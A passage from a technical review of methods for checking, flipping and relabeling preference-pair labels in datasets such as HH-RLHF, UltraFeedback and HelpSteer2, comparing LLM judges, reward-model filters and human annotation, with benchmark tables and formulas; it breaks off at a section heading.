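The team trained eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO and averaged their scores over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, math and code. UltraMix beat TuluDPO for all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.5% and TruthfulQA from 56.8% to 63.3%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K rose from 76.8% to 82.7%, and MATH, a set of harder problems, from 43.1% to 49.6%. Both models gained between 0.8 and 1.8 points on instruction-following and code.

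The TruthfulQA gain needs some caution because UltraFeedback took part of its prompts from that benchmark. Without TruthfulQA, Llama's average gain over TuluDPO falls from 2.1 to 1.7 points.

### How much came from the label check

The best evidence on labels comes from a simpler experiment. Djuhera and colleagues removed only the pairs whose labels conflicted with the reward model from each of the five original datasets, then trained the same two models again.

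| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, checked pairs | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, checked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Scores improved in all ten comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. DPO itself adds little on these benchmarks, so that is a sizable improvement by comparison. Llama scored 50.09 before preference training, and dropping the contradicted pairs roughly doubled its gain from UltraFeedback, from 1.3 points to 2.8. On TuluDPO, the gain grew by only a quarter. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset outside the original five, the check added 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen.

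All ten comparisons showed improvement, which is unlikely to be luck, though they share models and benchmarks. A few benchmarks account for much of the change. On TuluDPO, nearly half of Qwen's gain comes from MATH, and more than half of Llama's comes from TruthfulQA and one reasoning test. Djuhera and colleagues also did not train on random subsets of the same size, so some of the benefit could come from shorter training, as in the studies with only a tenth of the data. Shorter training seems less likely to explain the whole gain here, because larger datasets generally did better in this setup.

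They also removed parts of the UltraMix recipe to see what each part contributed.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO, label check | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| Five datasets, label check only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, prompt quality only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix recipe without label check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| First UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
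| Final UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Adding the label check to TuluDPO raises Llama's score by 1.0 point and Qwen's by 0.9, while leaving it out of the UltraMix recipe lowers them by 3.2 and 3.3. The recipe uses the reward model both to check labels and to remove pairs with a low-scoring chosen response. If the version without the label check also lacks the second filter, part of the larger difference comes from filtering for response quality.

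The label check also did not make up for a poor mixture. When it was the only filter, the five datasets together scored about 2 points below TuluDPO, and Llama's accuracy on MATH fell from 22.7% to 13.8%. A correct label evidently doesn't make a pair useful if the prompt is weak or the mixture has too few examples of some skill.

The paper doesn't compare the first UltraMix with the label-checked TuluDPO, which did better with Llama and equally well with Qwen. The prompt ratings, score thresholds and four extra sources therefore added nothing measurable until the team adjusted the task mix. That adjustment raised the average by 1.9 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen. These gains were larger than those from the label check on any original dataset, except for Qwen with HelpSteer2, where the two gains differed only by rounding.

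The effect of the task mix is hard to judge, partly because the team added pairs after seeing which benchmarks had suffered and then tested on the same benchmarks, which favors the final version. The additions were also larger than the totals suggest. Going by the published shares, the last step had a net increase of 3,000 pairs, but it added about 12,000 pairs from TuluDPO and removed about 9,000 from UltraFeedback. Llama's 0.7-point gain in this step therefore can't come from 3,000 instruction pairs alone. The duplicate filter may be responsible for the shift between datasets, since it keeps whichever version of a prompt has the higher-scoring chosen response.

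Djuhera and colleagues also argue that the direction of the score gap matters more than its size. On HelpSteer3, keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps lowered the average by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen, although this discarded far more data than the label check. Their other comparison is unreliable because the scores listed for a gap filter combined with the prompt filter are identical to the first UltraMix's on all 14 benchmarks for both models, which suggests a copying error.

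None of the benchmarks measures whether people or an LLM judge would prefer the new model's responses. The experiments show that dropping contradicted pairs can slightly improve skills with checkable answers, but they provide little evidence about tone, helpfulness in open conversation or harmlessness, where the labels in HH-RLHF are most disputed.

### When the judge has different criteria

On such questions, a judge may reject a label because it uses different criteria than the annotator did. Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources and had 21 language models, from under 1 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, pick the better response. On the 11 sources with preference labels, nine labeled by people and two by AI, the models agreed with the existing label 63.5% of the time on average.

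The average includes some very weak judges. Kimi-K3, which had the highest agreement across all 17 sources, reached about 68% on these 11. It agreed with 64.2% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 72.9% in OpenAI's summary comparisons. Those figures are close to human agreement on the same data, which was 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers and 73% among OpenAI's researchers. On RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly better response, Kimi-K3 agreed with 93.1% of the labels. A strong model's labels are thus much like those of one more careful annotator, and relabeling HH-RLHF with Kimi-K3 would change more than a third of the labels.

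To find out why judges disagree, Cao and colleagues also asked each model to compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy. Two judges who picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons where both gave a consistent answer. In one pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over the better response. All 19 found the second response more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found the first more insightful, but they differed in how they weighed these attributes.

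Agreement was weaker on some of the most important attributes. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response had the more correct final answer only 66% of the time, and on which was more factually accurate only 64%. Where they disagreed on these attributes, one judge may be wrong, so flipping the label could fix an error or introduce one.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether new weights would bring the judges closer to the labels. They kept each judge's attribute comparisons, written as a vector $\mathbf{d}$, and fitted a weight for each attribute to three quarters of a dataset's labels:

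$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(b + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

On the remaining quarter, average agreement across the 11 sources rose from 63.5% to 68.5%. For Kimi-K3 it rose from about 68% to 72%. The gain varied widely between datasets.

| Dataset | Judge's own verdict | With fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| OpenAI summaries | 60.3% | 66.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.7% | 75.5% |
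| HelpSteer2 | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 62.1% | 78.5% |

Different criteria therefore account for some of the labels a judge would flip. New weights removed about 5 of the 36.5 points of disagreement, or a seventh. The true share could be higher, since one set of weights per dataset can't capture criteria that change with the prompt. It could also be lower, because the fitted model always picks a winner while a judge can call a tie. One small judge agreed with only 33.7% of the summary labels, far below chance, which suggests that ties or unreadable answers counted as errors. If so, some of the gain comes from forcing a choice.

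Another result suggests more strongly that judges differ in their criteria. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges had both judged at least 20 attributes consistently and agreed on all of them. The judges still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Random variation and qualities outside the list of 87 may explain part of this, but disagreement about what the responses are like clearly doesn't explain every difference in the judges' choices.

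The choice of judge affects what a policy learns from a relabeled dataset. Gemma-4-31B gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness. A policy trained on either model's labels would learn that model's weighting, and an LLM judge with a similar weighting would then score the policy as improved. On 23% of all pairs, at least a third of the judges that gave a definite verdict disagreed with the majority. Consensus filtering with a strict threshold would keep the original labels on these pairs or drop the pairs, which avoids imposing one model's preferences where judges are split.

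A developer can also adjust the judge before relabeling. With 256 labels per dataset, fitted weights raised the agreement of four judges by 1.7 to 4.1 points, while fine-tuning the judges on the same labels changed it by −2.1 to +1.9 points. Listing the six most important attributes in the judge's prompt raised agreement by 1.2 to 3.0 points, but choosing those attributes required the full training set. Cao and colleagues did not train reward models or policies on the adjusted labels. Adjusting the judge requires reference labels more trustworthy than the old ones.

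## Relabeling by people: targeted correction, second annotation and disagreement

People are the usual source of trusted labels, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Having them judge every pair in HH-RLHF again would cost about as much as labeling a new dataset of the same size. Sending them only the pairs that look mislabeled is cheaper, as is collecting several careful judgments on a smaller set.

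### Sending people only the suspect pairs

Researchers at Microsoft and UCLA developed the method in *RLTHF*, which combines an LLM judge, a reward model and human annotators. It starts from pairs without labels and works on a random quarter of the dataset:

1. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini labels every pair, using a short description of the task and of what makes a response good.
2. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trains on these labels.
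3. The reward model scores both responses in every pair, and the method sorts the pairs by score gap. The gap falls steeply at first, levels off, and falls steeply again among the pairs whose labels the model contradicts. The two bends in this curve mark rough boundaries between trusted, doubtful and suspect pairs.
4. If the model contradicts a label as strongly as it supports those at the first bend, the method flips the label without asking anyone. People label the next most suspect pairs, amounting to 4% of the quarter in each round.
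5. The next training set includes four copies of every human-labeled pair, plus the LLM-labeled pairs with the largest gaps. It leaves out most of the doubtful middle at first and takes in more of it in later rounds, as the labels get cleaner.
6. A new reward model trains on this set, and the cycle starts again from the sorting step. After the last round, the final reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

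Without the extra copies, a few thousand human labels would have little influence beside tens of thousands of LLM labels, many of which repeat the same mistake.

On HH-RLHF, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people labeled 6% of the full dataset, or about 9,700 pairs. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they labeled 7%, or about 6,500 pairs. The reported gain per human label implies that labeling the same number of random pairs added only about one point on HH-RLHF and two on TL;DR.

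The human labels can't directly account for the whole gain, because GPT-4o was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs and people saw only 6% of them. The reward model must have applied what it learned from the corrections to similar pairs, which it did only when the training set favored the human labels. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the extra copies and the removal of doubtful pairs, the same amount of human labeling reached only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% for the cycle with no human labels. Spreading the labels over several rounds was also up to 4.2 points better than collecting them all at once.

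The policies improved too. The table shows the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter model after DPO against the same model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, on about 4,000 test prompts.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |
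| The datasets' original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

GPT-4o's labels did not improve the policy on HH-RLHF. The targeted method beat even full human labeling, by 2.4 points on HH-RLHF and 2.1 on TL;DR. Sampling error on these differences is about 1.1 points, and each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the method's lead over full human labeling is less certain than its lead over GPT-4o.

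### The "human" labels came from a reward model

When the method required a human label in these experiments, the researchers used the one already in the dataset rather than collecting a new one. They had first flipped the labels that disagreed with their reward model (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), because errors in the original labels would have counted against their method.

After that step, every label agrees with the reward model, so the "human" answers are the reward model's outputs. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a second network can learn to reproduce those outputs. This would explain the high accuracy, since 90% would be implausible on labels as inconsistent as HH-RLHF's original ones.

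Real annotators would also be less consistent, especially on the suspect pairs that the method sends them, and the method would copy each of their mistakes four times. So 6% is a best case for how little human work is enough. The experiment still shows that choosing the pairs well matters more than the number of labels, at least when the answers are consistent.

The appendix of *RLTHF* tests whether the flipping itself helped (last two rows of the table). DPO on the flipped labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, well beyond sampling error, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR, which could be chance. The test used self-cleaning, with no people involved. Its result conflicts with Yeh and Li's benchmark, where flipping by reward gap lowered the average reward on HH-RLHF. This may be because the benchmark also fine-tuned its model on the newly chosen responses, whereas the *RLTHF*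 test seems to have changed only the labels for DPO.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same pairs

The annotators of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 rated two responses separately and then compared them directly in the same task. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released the comparisons some months after the ratings. The comparisons allow a test that changes the kind of label while keeping the same prompts and responses, though they aren't a second attempt to answer the same question.

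Three to five people compared each pair. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both, but they could not declare a tie. The team scored these answers from −3 to 3 and averaged the three closest scores for each pair. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three were more than two points apart and another 22% whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Cohen's kappa, weighted so that larger disagreements count more, rose from 0.489 to 0.878, again partly because the filter selects for agreement.

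The team then retrained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on different versions of the labels. Each run started from a model that had already been trained on the helpfulness ratings and scored 93.0 on RewardBench.

| Labels for further training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, fully filtered | 93.7 |
| Comparisons, with wide disagreements kept | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, with wide disagreements kept and all answers used | 92.3 |
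| Ratings converted into preference pairs | 92.9 |

Only the model trained on the filtered comparisons improved on the starting model. This suggests that the tenth of the pairs on which annotators disagreed most did enough harm to cancel the benefit of the rest. The differences are small, though, and the team picked the best of several training settings and checkpoints by RewardBench score. Removing 42 training prompts that resembled RewardBench prompts lowered the score from 93.7 to 93.3, so a gap of 0.4 points between two versions means little.

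The kind of label had a clearer effect on policies. After DPO on the comparisons, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 40.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.6% after DPO on the converted ratings and 38.1% before either. On Arena-Hard, DPO on the comparisons again scored higher than DPO on the converted ratings, at 52.8% against 47.7%, but the original model scored higher than both, at 55.7%. Converting ratings into pairs evidently loses useful information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. The two versions therefore didn't contain exactly the same pairs, which may explain some of the difference.

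### Experts, crowdworkers and a second look at HH-RLHF

The MultiPref dataset gives an idea of what would change if a developer replaced crowd labels with expert ones. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs with four labels each, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field). Both sets of labels were new, so MultiPref doesn't correct an older dataset.

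*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared expert and crowdworker labels on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and picked opposite winners on 9.2%. Over the whole dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one settles disagreements within each group.

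The expert labels are not an obvious standard either, because the two experts who judged a pair gave different answers half the time, again counting ties. Agreement between two experts therefore matters more than having a label from one expert.

Switching from expert to crowd labels also changed the win rates of the six models in MultiPref by −2.1 to +2.8 points. If one group of judges finds that a cleaning method improves a policy's win rate by two points, a different group could find no improvement.

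Jha also found that three language models agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. The difference was 3.7 to 6.9 points on pairs where the model picked the same response in either order. Over all pairs it was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the models it could be zero. The reason for this tendency is unknown, but if it is real, an LLM judge is a poor substitute for expert relabeling. The study trained no reward models, so it doesn't show whether expert labels lead to better ones.

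Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) re-annotated a small part of HH-RLHF in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs, half from the helpfulness data and half from the harmlessness data. Two people judged each pair, and each did so twice, once by rating the responses separately and once by comparing them. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

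When comparing, the two people gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, with "no preference" as a third option. About 13% of the comparisons and 10% of the ratings differed so much that the researchers called the item ambiguous. The ambiguous items in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter. People may disagree on a pair under one set of instructions but agree under another, so a fixed list of "bad pairs" in HH-RLHF would depend heavily on the instructions. Combining all four judgments only raised agreement on the ambiguous pairs from strongly negative to slightly below chance, and the researchers concluded that the effect would be similar to discarding them.

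### Few studies retrain a model on human relabeling

Only a few studies from 2025 and 2026 had people relabel existing pairs and then retrained a model on the result. In one of them, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human labels raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 points when they also had guidance for each pair. *RLTHF* only simulated its annotators. There is hardly any evidence on how expert relabeling affects the trained models.

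Cost is probably one reason. A developer that can pay for careful annotation may prefer to spend the money on new responses from current models. NVIDIA did so with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), releasing more than 40,000 new human-annotated samples instead of revising HelpSteer2. Another reason may be that ordinary annotators can no longer add much. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can still improve them. The small gain from unaided annotators in the Skywork experiment is consistent with this, though it is a single result.

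### Mistakes or differences of taste

A more basic objection to relabeling is that many disputed labels reflect differences in taste and criteria, which no new label can correct.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, make the strongest empirical case for this. They obtained the individual labels that the published versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had combined, and looked for pairs on which annotators preferred different responses. Leaving out cases where no one had more than a slight preference, they found disagreement on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read a sample from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

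| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals in two different styles | 20% | 0% |
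| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. It's hard to call an annotator's preference for either response wrong without knowing what the user wanted.

Still, the table doesn't show that annotators rarely make mistakes, because it has no row for carelessness or misreading. "Errors in a response" means that the response contained a mistake, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. Since most pairs of responses differ in length or format, a reader looking for a reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even if an annotator just clicked the wrong button. The samples were also small, with 100 pairs per dataset to develop the categories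 and 50 more to check that readers applied them consistently.

A better test is to ask the same person twice, because real tastes, unlike slips, should persist. The HH-RLHF study by Dsouza and Kovatchev comes close to this. A person's ratings and comparison of the same pair pointed to opposite winners 12% of the time. Two different people contradicted each other 19% of the time when comparing and 14% when rating. People contradicted themselves nearly as often as they contradicted someone else, so stable differences in taste can hardly explain most of the disagreement in that sample. The test is imperfect because rating and comparing are different tasks and may bring out different opinions.

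Mislabeling and differences in taste probably explain disagreements on different pairs. In Yeh and colleagues' 2024 study, when all eight reward models and the human readers rejected an HH-RLHF label, the readers usually attributed the label to a mistake. Taste is a more likely explanation when careful judges disagree with each other.

On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that an LLM judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%), so its verdicts don't show which pairs are divisive. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Relabeling such pairs with this judge would resolve most of these safety disputes in favor of compliance, without anyone having chosen that policy.

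### Dropping, softening or modeling the spread

The simplest way to handle disagreement between annotators is to drop the pairs they disagree on. The best evidence for this comes from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who gained one point on RewardBench by removing pairs with wide disagreement, though Stiennon and colleagues found that similar filtering generally hurt on TL;DR. Dropping divisive pairs also leaves the model with no information about how to handle them, and RewardBench can't measure this loss because its pairs mostly have a clear winner.

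Another option is to keep every pair but give doubtful labels less weight. The NVIDIA team multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". This raised the RewardBench score from 92.7 with equal weights to 93.7. The same weighting made no clear difference to policies trained by DPO.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how far to trust each label during training. Suppose the policy gives a label the probability $p$, and the annotator who supplied it is right with probability $q$. The chance that the label is correct is then

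$$w = \frac{p\,q}{p\,q + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

The loss treats the pair as a mixture, with weight $w$ on the recorded label and $1-w$ on the reverse. After each step, the method moves $q$ toward the average $w$ of that annotator's labels. If an annotator is right 80% of the time and the policy gives a label a probability of 0.2, $w$ is 0.5, so the label and its reverse count equally. At a probability of 0.05, $w$ falls to 0.17, so the pair mostly counts as flipped. Each update has the same direction as in Xu and colleagues' loss for feature-dependent errors, but uses an error rate for each annotator instead of each pair.

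Adding the method to DPO and three related algorithms improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 points. The researchers also report gains on MultiPref, where they could tell annotators apart. But the method assumes that every pair has one right answer. Someone with unusual but consistent tastes looks like an unreliable annotator, so the method will reduce the influence of that person's labels or even reverse them. It handles errors more gently than dropping does, but it doesn't answer the objection about taste.

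A reward model can instead predict the spread of opinion. Zhang and colleagues trained one that gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. The difference between two responses A and B, as a randomly chosen annotator would see it, then follows a bell curve:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B\big)$$

Here $\rho$ reflects how similarly people judge the two responses, and training sets it according to how many annotators called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. If A's mean is one point higher, about 7% of annotators should prefer B when the curve's standard deviation is 1, and about 31% when it is 3. An ordinary reward model gives only the one-point gap in both cases.

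The team trained 8-billion-parameter models on the individual labels and tested them on 500 pairs from each dataset. Accuracy is the share of individual labels the model predicted correctly. Detection is the chance that the model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair annotators agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
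|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Ordinary, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |

Modeling the spread did not reduce accuracy, and it detected some of the disagreement that ordinary models missed entirely. Giving an ordinary model all the individual labels didn't help, so the improvement comes from the model's design. A second design, which predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate, at 65.9%.

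Detection scores of around 0.6 are still low, so using this model to drop divisive pairs would also remove many on which people agree. Training it requires several labels per pair with the individual answers preserved, which rules out HH-RLHF and most of TL;DR. The researchers did not train a policy with it, so there is no evidence yet that modeling disagreement changes how a model behaves.

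## Human-guided curation of millions of public pairs

A small set of careful human labels can guide models that judge tens of millions of preference pairs, which are too many for people to reread by hand. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, published by the AI company Skywork in July 2025, is the largest published test of this idea. The team gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public datasets, kept 26 million, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on them. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The team had first tried to generate new responses to the same prompts but could not afford to do so at this scale. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

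### Gold labels and guided LLM labels

The first stage covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs. Before anyone judged a pair, language models wrote a description of it that gave the type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what qualities the user would want, and a guideline for judging that pair. When people checked 500 descriptions, they agreed with the task type in 96% of cases and with the objective-or-subjective label in 87%. They rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average.

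Annotators then judged some of the pairs with the description in front of them, correcting it where necessary. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult other models, but they made the final decisions, which are the gold labels.

A group of language models labeled other pairs, and these "silver" labels trained the reward model. After each round, the team tested the reward model on the gold pairs to find its weak spots. If $p$ is the probability that it gives to the human verdict on a gold pair, the method fetches up to $k$ similar pairs from the unlabeled pool:

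$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A gold pair that the reward model gets wrong brings in eight new pairs. A pair that it gets right with a probability of 0.6 brings in four, and one that it gets right with a probability of 0.95 brings in one. Most of the new labeling therefore goes to the kinds of prompts the model handles badly.

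The language models label each new pair using up to eight similar gold pairs and their human verdicts as a guide. They see the two responses in random order. The method first combines each model's repeated answers, then combines the verdicts across models. It also uses the gold pairs to find where the reward model fails.

### Filtering the remaining millions

The second stage involved no new human labels. Its labels came from models or automatic rules, because the team had assigned all the originally human-labeled pairs to the first stage.

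The best reward model from the first stage scored both responses in each pair. If its scores contradicted the label, LLM judges reviewed the pair, again with similar gold examples in the prompt. The team also trained a second, "gold" reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They used a form of consensus filtering, keeping a pair only if the gold model supported the original label and either the first reward model or the LLM judges did too.

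The filter rejected about 14 million pairs. The team trained its main models only on the 26 million that passed, but it also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all 40 million, with the labels of the rejected pairs flipped.

### Four ways to use the same pool

The most informative experiment compares treatments of the pool as it grew during the first stage. After every round, the team trained a reward model on all the pairs collected so far and averaged its scores on six benchmarks. These runs used an early version of the dataset. The table shows selected rounds.

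| Pool | Original labels | Filtered | Filtered and corrected | Models alone, filtered | Models alone, filtered and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 3 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 72.0 | 71.5 |
| Round 5 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

"Filtered" keeps only the pairs whose labels passed review, and "corrected" adds the rejected pairs back with their labels flipped. In the last two columns, a reward model and LLM judges reviewed the labels without human-labeled examples.

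After eight rounds, filtering had added 6.8 points to the score with original labels, and flipping the rejected pairs added another 4.0. Curation by models alone added about two points in total. The team found that reward models trained on similar samples of the uncurated data can differ by up to 0.6 points, so chance can't explain the larger gaps.

The first row comes closest to isolating the effect of relabeling, because it includes only the seed data. Correcting that data raised the score from 70.0 to 73.0. With the original labels, the score stayed below 73.0 in every later round, even though the pool grew to about ten times its initial size.

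Even when the team added 12 million unchecked pairs in the second stage, the reward model did not surpass the one trained on the seed data. Cleaned pairs continued to help, most of all in the second stage.

### Public datasets one by one and all together

The team also trained a reward model on each of about 40 popular datasets and one on all of them. The average for these models covers seven benchmarks, including the newer and harder RewardBench 2.

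| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model | 69.4 |
| All datasets together | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-teaming data | 44.8 |

The combined data scored half a point below the best single dataset. That difference is too small to show that combining datasets does harm, but the extra pairs brought no visible benefit. A collection labeled as 80,000 pairs scored 68.9, slightly higher than the 68.7 for one labeled as 700,000.

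On votes from the public Chatbot Arena, the model trained on HH-RLHF data picked the preferred response only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Wrong labels could explain this low score, but so could the choice of data. A model that learns only from harmful prompts may come to favor cautious answers, which people rarely want for ordinary requests.

### Why flipping works here

Flipping lowered the reward in most of Yeh and Li's tests. It probably succeeded here because far more of the flips were right.

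To check the second-stage filter, people judged random samples of the pairs it had kept and flipped. They agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the flipped ones. With Skywork's two older reward models as the filter, agreement was 69% to 72% on kept pairs and 57% to 61% on flipped ones. The gold reward model on its own reached 84% and 88%, so most of the improvement came from training on human-verified pairs, and the consensus rule added a little more.

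The table uses the clean-equivalent formula to show how much this accuracy is worth. It applies the two agreement rates to the final dataset and treats the human verdicts as correct.

| Version of the data | Pairs | Wrong labels | Clean equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 40 million | 41% | 1.2 million |
| Rejected pairs dropped | 26 million | 14% | 13.5 million |
| Rejected pairs flipped | 40 million | 12% | 23.2 million |

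With 26 million kept pairs at this noise rate, flipping the other 14 million is better than dropping them only if more than about 66% of the flips are correct. The older reward models are below that threshold, and the new filter is well above it. In the experiment without human guidance, flipping changed the score by between −0.8 and +0.3 points, which suggests that close to 66% of its flips were correct.

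The implied noise rate of 41% is much higher than most estimates for HH-RLHF. One reason may be that the second-stage labels came from automatic sources, such as weak judges or the assumption that a stronger model always writes the better response. These labels depend less on human taste, so flipping them is less likely to erase a real preference. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how well flipping would work on a dataset labeled by people.

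The formula also overestimates the value of the unchecked pairs. At a noise rate of 41%, 12 million of them should carry as much information as about 360,000 clean pairs, several times the size of the seed dataset. They didn't help, perhaps because many of the wrong labels favor the same irrelevant feature instead of being random.

Results on RM-Bench are consistent with this explanation. Its hard section contains pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style. Skywork's older 8-billion-parameter model got 49.3% of these right. The new one, built on the same base model, got 86.5%, and the version that also trained on flipped pairs got 93.5%. In early experiments, the team noticed that mixing pairs with opposite preferences taught reward models to rely on cues such as text format.

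The flipped pairs are the least tested part of the dataset. The team lacked the budget to examine them thoroughly and warns that some of the rejected pairs may have been correct or useful. The model trained on all 40 million pairs has the highest scores, but *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s project page calls it experimental and recommends it only for research.

### Which parts of the process mattered

In separate experiments on the first round alone, filtering the new pairs with LLM judges but no human examples raised the average by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Human curation added 2.3 points, and showing the LLM judges similar gold examples added 0.9.

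The human contribution depended heavily on what the annotators had to work with.

| What annotators used | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No curation, seed model | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with a written description | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The same annotators labeled a different sample of pairs in each condition. Before curation, the scores from these samples differed by no more than 0.6 points, so chance could explain the 0.4-point gain but not the gain from the full protocol.

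It's hard to say how much of that gain comes from the people. The annotation process prioritized objective questions, and a language model marked each response to these as correct or incorrect before an annotator read it. The annotator could overrule the model, but many people would have little basis for doing so on a difficult math problem. The experiment shows the value of people and tools together, but it didn't test the same tools under the same protocol without people.

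The team also relabeled the gold pairs with several methods and measured how often the new labels matched the gold ones. People working without language models matched 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. LLM judges without human guidance matched 75% and 63%, but with human guidance and similar gold examples they matched 93% and 84%.

These figures don't prove that the guided judges are more accurate than people. Language models helped make the gold labels, which favors methods that use such models. The gold examples also came from the same annotators and protocol as the answers, so the judges learn to reproduce that team's decisions. This is what one wants when filtering a large dataset by a chosen standard, but it is weaker evidence that the standard is right.

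### Would better judges make the people unnecessary?

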